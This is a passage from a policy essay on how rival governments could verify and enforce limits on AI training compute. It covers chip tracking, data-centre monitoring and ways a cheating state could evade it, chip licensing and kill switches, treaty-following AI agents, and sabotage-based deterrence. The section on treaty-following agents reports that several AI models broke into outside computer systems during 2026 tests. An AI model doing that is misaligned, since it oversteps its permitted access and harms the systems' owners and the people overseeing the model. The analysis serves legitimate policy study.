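Some of this could begin under existing export controls. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look for checks that BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce within about a year. These would establish whether a chip is still where it should be, whether its users are legitimate and whether they are using it for a forbidden purpose. The same checks could later help monitor an international agreement.

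Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking chips would be technically sufficient today. A thief could still take chips in transit, and a small theft would matter more under a low limit. Hidden chip factories are less of a worry for now, because a plant that makes advanced chips is too large and complex to build in secret. But their analysis has a serious gap, because it does not consider how the United States and China would check each other's tracking. Chinese chip plants are under Beijing's authority, and foreign suppliers' records would reveal less about those plants' output as China learned to make its own memory.

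### Watching the declared chips

Monitors can learn little about what a data centre's chips are doing by visiting it, so they would need other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six sources. If fully developed, each could establish compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Source | What it could provide | Main difficulty |
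|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A log of what each chip ran | Each side must trust chips it did not make |
| Devices on network cables | A record of data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check that declared jobs account for all the computing | Analysing the results needs a separate trusted computer |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
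| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Informants and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

Network traffic can help reveal large training runs because thousands of chips working on one model must constantly exchange results, whereas running a finished model usually takes much less communication. Monitors could measure the traffic and power use of known jobs and then look for the same patterns elsewhere. They could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, which would slow a large training run without affecting most ordinary use. MIRI cautions that such indirect methods are hard to rely on against a determined cheater, especially as developers find ways to train with less communication.

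Rerunning declared work gives stronger evidence. The operator keeps a record of every job. Monitors pick some of these records at random, repeat the calculations on a computer they trust and compare the results. If 1 per cent of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the sample must contain about 3,000 records to give the same chance.

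Sampling cannot reveal work that the operator never recorded. Monitors would therefore compare the total computation in the declared jobs with what the chips could have done, estimated from their power use. The IAEA accounts for plutonium in much the same way, and both methods can miss a lot at a large site. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second (40 per cent of top speed), and monitors can account for 95 per cent of the work. The missing 5 per cent equals the output of 5,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in six days.

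*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers how strict the checks would have to be at data centres that claim only to run finished models. To slow training substantially, monitors would need at least one of the following:

- proof that accounts for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation;
- a wipe of the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy a training run's progress;
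- enough rerunning of outputs to leave less than 0.01 per cent of their capacity for hidden data.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

Honest operators will also fail some checks. A cosmic ray can flip a digit in a chip's memory, and software has bugs. At a million checks a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce about one false alarm a day. If monitors treated every failed check as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they routinely dismissed failures, a cheater could pass off a violation as a malfunction. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, recommends testing the equipment beforehand to learn which errors are common. The parties would also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, ending in a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating.

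Koopmanschap and Barten would have the operator switch off a group of chips when monitors could not tell what it was doing. Monitors can confirm that a chip has no power far more easily than what it is calculating, so a total shutdown is the easiest rule to check. But it would also end all legitimate use of the chips. Better monitoring would let more of that use continue, which would make an agreement easier to accept.

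### Finding hidden data centres

Epoch AI's public research gives some idea of how much outsiders can learn without a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. They think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. The Chinese figure is probably too low, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* does not explicitly count smuggled chips.

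Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15 per cent of the world's stock. The figure appears to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites in late 2025, when the world total was about 15 million H100-equivalents. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing power. This fast progress suggests that much of the missing stock had not been found for lack of searching, rather than because it was hidden.

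Epoch AI's researchers look for new data centres in the news and in satellite images, then study building permits, company statements and cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much computing a building holds. The method also works in China, at least when the owner is not hiding the site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts (MW).

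Satellites are good at finding data centres that use about 10 MW or more, the power that some 10,000 H100s use. A cluster of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are rare on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program detected every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. The 10 MW limit is therefore based on a single piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

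Satellite images do not show what the computers inside a building are doing. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, most of them built for ordinary business. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, which use large amounts of power for a different kind of calculation. Inspectors can therefore use satellite images to list sites to visit, but they still have to go inside to check how the computers are being used.

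Electricity records can help shorten that list. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a busy data centre draws nearly the same amount around the clock. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but a load of 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 H100s, is typical of a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of those. Monitors would also need the power company's help, which a cheating government could prevent. A site with its own generators might not appear in the records.

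People may report secret computing sites that instruments fail to detect. If each employee at a site had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a site with 200 employees would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure that year. With 20 employees, the chance would be only 18 per cent. A government could reduce the chance of exposure by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families, while monitors could increase it by offering informants money and asylum.

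These methods work less well against a country trying to hide a cluster, for instance inside a factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be hard to conceal. They treat the million or so unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very high because a cheater would have to obtain all of those chips and bring them together.

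### How quickly a hidden cluster could break a limit

If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, a cluster of 10,000 performs 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. It reaches 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days, and 10^27 FLOP in about eight years. The table gives the times for other cluster sizes.

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
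| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

MIRI's draft treaty assumes that each chip does 10^15 useful operations per second, which would shorten all these times by 60 per cent.

Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would finish a prohibited run within the five days that the MIRI draft gives an accused country to explain itself, so monitors would have to find the cluster before its owner switched it on. They would have a better chance while the cheater was still collecting chips and building the site. The largest data centres take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI, though a smaller cluster in an existing building could be ready much sooner. A limit of 10^27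 FLOP would give monitors far more time to catch the same 10,000 chips, but a hidden cluster of 100,000 would still break it in less than a year.

The IAEA sets its inspection schedule by how quickly a state could turn each material into bomb parts. Monitors of computing could set theirs by how quickly a cheater could exceed the agreed limit, aiming to detect violations within days if the limit is low and within months if it is high. They would need to keep shortening these targets because the time needed to exceed a given limit is falling.

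### Better methods and scattered sites

MIRI's researchers cite a rate at which better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. If that rate holds, a developer two years from now could match a model trained with 10^27 FLOP today by using one-ninth as much compute. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would then need about ten and a half months instead of eight years, so a cheater could wait two years for better methods and still finish training in under three years in total.

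More efficient chips make the problem worse, because a site can do more computing before it becomes visible. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each H100-equivalent uses about one kilowatt. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, already uses only about 0.84 kilowatts each, based on Epoch AI's figures of 1,246 MW for 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. The Huawei site in Inner Mongolia uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a secret cluster of Chinese chips would at present be easier to spot than one of smuggled Nvidia chips.

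Developers are also learning to split a training run between distant sites. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would match one cluster of 10,000 if little efficiency were lost, yet each site would draw only about 1 MW and look like an ordinary building. MIRI points out that monitoring only large data centres encourages cheaters to scatter their chips this way. This is a strong argument for tracking the chips themselves, and it also favours a low ceiling on undeclared clusters, such as the 16 H100-equivalents in the MIRI draft.

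Even perfect tracking of AI chips would leave out consumer graphics cards, which people buy to play games. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that the most powerful of these are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. They suggest that an agreement might have to cover these cards or require built-in limits on their use for AI. Monitors could hardly track every card gamers buy, so built-in limits look more practical, though they would not affect cards people already own.

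### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

A record detailed enough to expose cheating also contains a laboratory's code, training data and customer messages. According to War on the Rocks, the engineering task is to separate evidence of compliance from everything else monitors might learn.

The main tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The working draft on low-trust verification combines hashes with random checks:

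1. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables calculate hashes of everything that passes through. The monitors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
2. The monitors later choose some of the hashes at random and ask the operator to produce the data behind them.
3. The operator loads the data into a sealed computer with no outside connection. This computer confirms that the data match the hashes, reruns the work and tests it against the agreed rules.
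4. The monitors receive only an answer in a form agreed beforehand, such as pass or fail.

The operator cannot substitute harmless data after learning which jobs the monitors have chosen, because the new data would not match the old hashes.

The two sides would struggle to find a computer they both trust, since each would suspect one that the other had built. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would jointly build, maintain and guard. They also prefer monitoring devices outside the AI chips to new features inside them. Inspectors cannot verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, whereas a simple device can use older technology that both sides can examine. The working draft goes further and would have each side check the results on its own machines, so that neither has to trust the other's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster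 I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has the same aim for all the data entering and leaving a cluster.

The idea has supporters in both countries. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, presents private computation as a way for the two governments to verify a treaty without giving up their secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or its data.

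War on the Rocks objects that a long series of monitoring results shows when a laboratory is busy and how often it runs experiments, even if each result is only a pass or fail. Better cryptography would not remove this problem. An analyst could combine the results with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and published research to estimate when the next model will be ready. As AI improves, it will extract more from the same data, including data that monitors stored years earlier. A government therefore has to consider what a rival may later infer from these records as well as what the rival can infer now.

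Monitors could reduce the leak by reporting less often or after a delay. But a month's delay would be useless against a cluster that breaks the limit in three days. The parties could also promise to delete old records, though neither could prove it had kept no copy.

This objection is a better reason to collect as little information as possible than to reject monitoring altogether. Rivals already watch each other's data centres and recruitment, and a laboratory loses much less if they learn its timetable than if they obtain its code. A leak is more serious when the cluster also serves an army or an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment so that they can admit inspectors later.

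### How soon the checks could work

Baker and colleagues think governments could introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work with little preparation, though nobody knows how well these would work against a determined state. They expect that cheaters could get round the technical checks, inside and outside the chips, until researchers make substantial progress. Their judgement concerns projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it does not cover the smallest clusters that MIRI's draft would forbid.

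Harack and colleagues reach a similar verdict. They say governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and install, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread through the world's stock of chips. These estimates allow for training scattered across sites, fast progress in methods and highly secret uses of AI, so an agreement that covered only commercial laboratories might be ready sooner. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expect only limited verification even after five years.

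AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for new technology. Under its proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading laboratories, with access to staff messages, code and records of chip use. The article concedes this would expose trade secrets but says rivals can steal most of them anyway. It disagrees with Harack and colleagues more about how much secrecy a country must keep than about what inspectors could detect. President Trump has said that a leading country does not open its work to others, so the United States would probably refuse this arrangement now. Inspectors inside a laboratory would not find a secret project elsewhere, so the article relies on chip records, satellites and electricity use to detect one.

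On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the United States and China could turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that each could check. They discuss three approaches meant to complement one another, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say only that the methods "vary in maturity" and need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. This is more cautious than Harack's five-year estimate, but does not contradict it. They also consider how to develop methods that both countries would trust. That may matter as much as the technology, because neither government is likely to rely on a device that the other designed alone.

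None of these researchers thinks the technical checks are ready for a treaty between rivals. By the end of a five-year programme to prepare them, developers would also need far less compute for the same ability. Harack and colleagues allowed for this in their checks on declared data centres, but satellites and electricity records would have to reveal clusters far smaller than they can now.

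## What could follow a detected breach

Detecting a secret training run does not stop it. Some government must then decide how to respond, and a state that is considering cheating will try to predict that response. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this argument in his essay "After Detection—What?", published in Foreign Affairs in January 1961. Governments were then debating how to detect secret nuclear tests.

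### Iklé's question

Iklé argued that even near-certain detection will not deter a state that thinks it can discourage, evade or absorb the reaction. In an earlier memorandum for the research institute RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he discussed four kinds of reaction: world opinion, the injured country's political response, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty, and measures that go further.

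Fred Iklé expected little from world opinion because its memory is short, according to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. He thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. He also thought that merely restoring the old military situation would do little to deter a cheater, whose view he summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

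Suppose a successful secret breach is worth G and monitors catch it with probability p. If the only penalty is the end of the treaty, and the cheater would not miss it, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G, which is positive unless detection is certain. Deterrence is easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because both players value the deal they would lose. An extra penalty P deters the cheater only if pP is greater than (1 − p)G. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, P must be more than a quarter of G. With a 50 per cent chance, it must be more than G. Iklé concluded that the injured side must show that it is ready both to pay for more weapons and to risk a faster arms race.

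Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had built many of the institutions that were missing when Iklé wrote. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, and several had their own bodies for handling violations. But it was still hard to assemble a coalition against a violator that threatened only some of the parties. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. Many allies had also stopped trusting American evidence after the United States failed to prove that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Roberts added that some governments found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

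Both problems would affect a computing agreement, because the countries best able to cut off a cheater's supplies might not be the ones the cheater threatened. Results from monitoring equipment that everyone had tested beforehand would probably persuade those countries more easily than one government's secret intelligence would.

Most recent research on AI verification stops at detection. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, divide an agreement into its rules, the institutions that settle disputes and punish violations, and the technical means of checking and control, but analyse only the last.

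### From exposure to air strikes

The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe. The timings are rough estimates.

| Response | Who would act | How soon it could take effect | Main cost to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exposure | Any government or research group with evidence | Days to publish, often years to change behaviour | May reveal its sources |
| Penalties on firms and executives | The firm's own government, or one whose market it needs | Days for an order to stop, years for a conviction | Legal work, and harm to a valuable firm |
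| Loss of chips, parts and cloud access | Governments of supplier countries | Hours for rented computing, months or years for chips and machines already delivered | Lost sales, and a stronger rival supply chain |
| Sanctions | A coalition of large economies | Weeks to impose, often years to hurt | Lost trade and counter-sanctions |
| Matching the breach | The injured state | Months | A new race |
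| Sabotage | Intelligence agencies or cyber forces | Hours, after long preparation | Retaliation, and loss of secret methods |
| Military strikes | Armed forces | Hours to days | Possible war |

Exposure works best on a government that cares about its standing and has little to lose by complying, as China did over CFC-11. It can also work on a more reluctant government if something else it wants depends on compliance. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation for six years, then agreed in 1989 to dismantle the radar after Washington made that a condition of a new arms treaty. In its study of this and three other cases, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) asks whether the violator had more at stake than the enforcers. A state that expected a decisive lead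 from AI would have a great deal at stake, so embarrassment alone would be unlikely to stop it.

Fines and prison sentences can deter a company's managers only if a government with power over them wants to enforce the law, so they are useless against a programme that the government itself is running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft treaty, would require each party to punish researchers who do banned work. It cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed the death penalty for some betrayals of nuclear secrets, as a possible model for severe penalties. Such penalties might lead a researcher who came across a forbidden method by accident to hide it, so the draft also calls for governments to set up a secure way to report such discoveries.

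A cloud company can close a customer's account at once, but a ban on chip sales doesn't stop a country from using the chips it already owns. The ban is therefore a weaker penalty under a strict cap than in an open race. In a race, a country that cannot buy new chips falls further behind each year, but under a cap as low as MIRI's, it could break the limit within hours or days using the chips it already had.

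Sanctions take longer still. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited them with helping to bring North Korea to an agreement in the 1990s. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite UN sanctions. The United States and China would also be much harder to isolate than North Korea, and China could retaliate by withholding rare earths.

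The naval powers relied on the threat of matching a breach with ships of their own. That threat suits an agreement meant to save money or preserve a balance of power, but it makes less sense for one meant to prevent a catastrophe, since a government that believed superintelligence might kill everyone would be threatening to build it. The MIRI draft does not list matching among its responses.

Sabotage would at least act on the forbidden project itself. Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. But Iran had far more centrifuges by 2013, so the attack at most delayed its program. The air strikes of 2025 did much more damage, but afterwards inspectors could no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium.

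### What the MIRI draft would authorise

Under the MIRI draft, an accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the executive council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

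A party could take protective action by itself, without waiting for the council, if it had credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was building superintelligence or about to try. Unless time was short, it would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to state publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

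Because the council works by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding that its own attack was unjustified, and protective action would be the main penalty either could impose on the other. The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe, because a government whose data centre had just been bombed would judge for itself whether the attack was proportionate. A country outside the agreement would have made no such promise. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter ties that right to an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a foreign training run counts as one.

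Scher and colleagues answer that states would consider force in any case, and that written conditions make the threat clearer and harder to misuse. They also want each country to gather its chips in declared sites, partly because this makes the chips easier to watch and to strike. Once the sites were known, that would strengthen deterrence, but it would also give a government that feared an attack a good reason to hide some of its chips. The same conflict between disclosure and security has kept inspectors out of much of Iran's nuclear programme.

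### Chips that need permission to run

Some engineers would rather build the response into the hardware. With offline licensing, a lock in each chip lets it do only a set amount of work before it needs a new licence. The licence is a short file with a digital signature, which the licensing authority creates with a secret key and the chip checks with a matching public key. The operator can load the file by hand, so the chip does not need an internet connection. If the authority stops issuing licences, the chip stops when its allowance runs out. A kill switch lets someone shut the chip down before then.

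The length of a licence determines how much computing a cheater could still do after a cut-off. Ten thousand H100s with 30 days left could perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI cap. To keep them under the cap of 10^24 FLOP, licences would have to expire in less than three days, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would need a new one every seven hours or less. With licences this short, every data centre would depend on the licensing authority operating without interruption.

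Location reports from a chip provide evidence, but they do not stop anyone from using the chip. The authority could combine location reporting with licensing by renewing licences only for chips that proved they were at a declared site. A smuggled chip would then soon lose its licence and become useless, whether or not anyone found it.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations, four include kill switches and three include offline licensing. Location checks are the closest to being used. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software for data-centre operators to monitor their chips, and the Chip Security Act is now before Congress. Treaty licensing is still a research proposal. The MIRI draft's commentary says that current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners bypass remote monitoring. Until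 more secure chips exist, it proposes that either inspectors stay on site or the chips stay switched off.

Tampering is a serious problem because the owner keeps the chip in its own building and can spend months attacking it. A method that works on one chip might unlock every chip of the same design. A thief who copied the authority's secret key could issue licences to anyone.

Deciding who holds the keys is as difficult as the engineering. If the United States and China both had to approve each licence, either could shut down the other's data centres by withholding approval. If approval from either were enough, each would license itself. A group of five holders, made up of the two countries and three others, would avoid both outcomes if any three could issue a licence, but only if the other three were independent of both governments.

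States are already wary of chips that another country could switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down from abroad. Nvidia denied that they contained kill switches or back doors. A country that accepted a kill switch would risk its hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories, if they ran on the same chips. MIRI also suggests moving important data centres to third countries, where the host could seize them if their owner left the agreement. This needs no new chip technology, but the owner would have to trust the host.

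### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes restraining the software instead. An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would obey the government that deployed it unless an instruction would breach a particular treaty. For instance, if two countries had agreed not to attack each other's power grids, an agent running cyber operations for one would refuse an order to attack the other's grid.

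The main attraction of AI agents that follow treaties is that compliance would no longer depend on catching and punishing violations. Governments might also need less intrusive monitoring if they knew in advance how each other's agents would behave. Developers already train commercial models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the laws of war. Agents would have to interpret unclear clauses, and the proposal considers having them apply the ordinary legal rules for interpreting treaties or follow the rulings of a special tribunal.

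Even the method's supporters say technical, legal and political hurdles remain. A rival would need proof that the agent it had examined was the one in use, and that the government had no unrestrained copy for secret work. An official could also lie to the agent about the purpose of a task. Present models are not reliable enough for governments to stake their security on them; in 2026, several broke into outside computer systems during tests. And if an agent refused to start a forbidden training run, human engineers could still start it themselves. The method looks more useful for limiting what military and intelligence agents may do than for capping training.

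### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states will restrain one another even without a treaty. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, they expect its rivals to sabotage the effort rather than accept the risk that the state will dominate them or lose control of the system. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Attacks could range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically destroying a data centre. The threat of such attacks is supposed to deter states from trying.

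The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence works differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this with a simple model. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy and winning a prize V. Otherwise it brings destruction D, and it costs I in either case. Attacking pays only if V is more than

[I + (1 − π)D] / π.

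If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must exceed 910 when the strike has a 10 per cent chance of success, but only about 12 when the chance is 90 per cent. Missiles that can survive an attack keep that chance low, so both sides can wait safely. Under the model's assumptions, the winner of a race to human-level AI would dominate its rival completely and the loser could not strike back, which makes waiting dangerous. MAIM is meant to replace the missing threat of retaliation with attacks made before anyone has won.

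Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that sabotage lacks the reliable retaliation behind nuclear deterrence, and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on identifying the attacker, because its purpose is to disable a project before it succeeds. This is a sound reply to those two objections, but the threat of sabotage must still deter the project's owner, and several critics doubt that it would.

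### Can rivals see and stop a project?

A state cannot attack at the right moment unless it knows how far its rival has got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that it often will not know. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new methods, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Progress may come in sudden bursts and at many laboratories at once. Spying can also look like an attempt to steal the technology, which would raise tensions further.

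A false alarm might lead to an attack on an ordinary commercial project, and false alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose that in any year a rival has a 5 per cent chance of being close to superintelligence, and that spies report the danger 90 per cent of the time when it is real and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge the danger but attribute it to the race itself. They argue that states unable to see each other's progress would be tempted to attack with or without a doctrine of deterrence, and that MAIM would at least encourage them to accept inspections. This reply is fair if leaders already think the race is a matter of survival. If they do not, a doctrine based on that premise could persuade them of it and so create the temptation to attack that it is supposed to manage.

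Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are vulnerable to attack because leading data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a few attacks on suppliers could hold up chip production for months or years. Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that this is enough, and says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The two claims are partly compatible, because an attacker could probably disrupt one known training run without destroying a whole industry. But the victim could start again elsewhere, especially if it had kept copies of its work.

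Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised a deeper objection. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may decide to continue and risk sabotage. In Iklé's terms, sabotage only restores the earlier situation, and the cheater still has a chance of not being stopped. David Abecassis makes a similar criticism in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state that continued would also have to spend heavily on defence, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify harsher measures. Such measures would supply the penalty that Iklé thought necessary, but they would also bring the two countries closer to war.

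### Red lines and escalation

Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. Abecassis replies that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this at months to years. They also think a red line can be useful without being exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would lead to a nuclear response, and nobody has yet taken down its power grid. Laws also use inexact words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave.

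The comparison with law is weak, because a court decides what "reasonable" means and two rival governments have no court. The proposed line is also hard to locate. AI companies are automating their research step by step, and there may be no single day when heavy assistance becomes full autonomy. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, so that no one moment would justify an attack. He also observed that neither American nor Chinese leaders seemed to see a decisive moment approaching. American companies have since automated more of their research, and no public evidence has emerged that China has sabotaged them. That counts against the prediction that states will inevitably act this way, although covert sabotage could remain secret and Beijing may think the danger is still some way off.

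MAIM's supporters want governments to control escalation by agreeing on a ladder of responses that starts with mild interference. They also want data centres built away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja believe the alternative is worse, since a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it saw no other way to disrupt its rivals. Their critics fear that the ladder would not prevent escalation, because each side might attack early if it expected the other to do so. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The two powers would also be making these decisions during other disputes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

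Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each spread out and protect its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient, based on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. If neither side could gain much by striking first, a false alarm would be less dangerous.

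Governments could not easily combine this approach with the MIRI draft or with MAIM, both of which need data centres to stay visible and easy to disable. Scattered, well-protected sites would make a surprise attack less tempting, but would make a treaty violation harder to find and stop. If one successful breach could be fatal, governments have reason to keep data centres vulnerable and accept the risk of a mistaken attack. But if progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, they would have time to respond by other means, and mistaken attacks would be the more serious threat.
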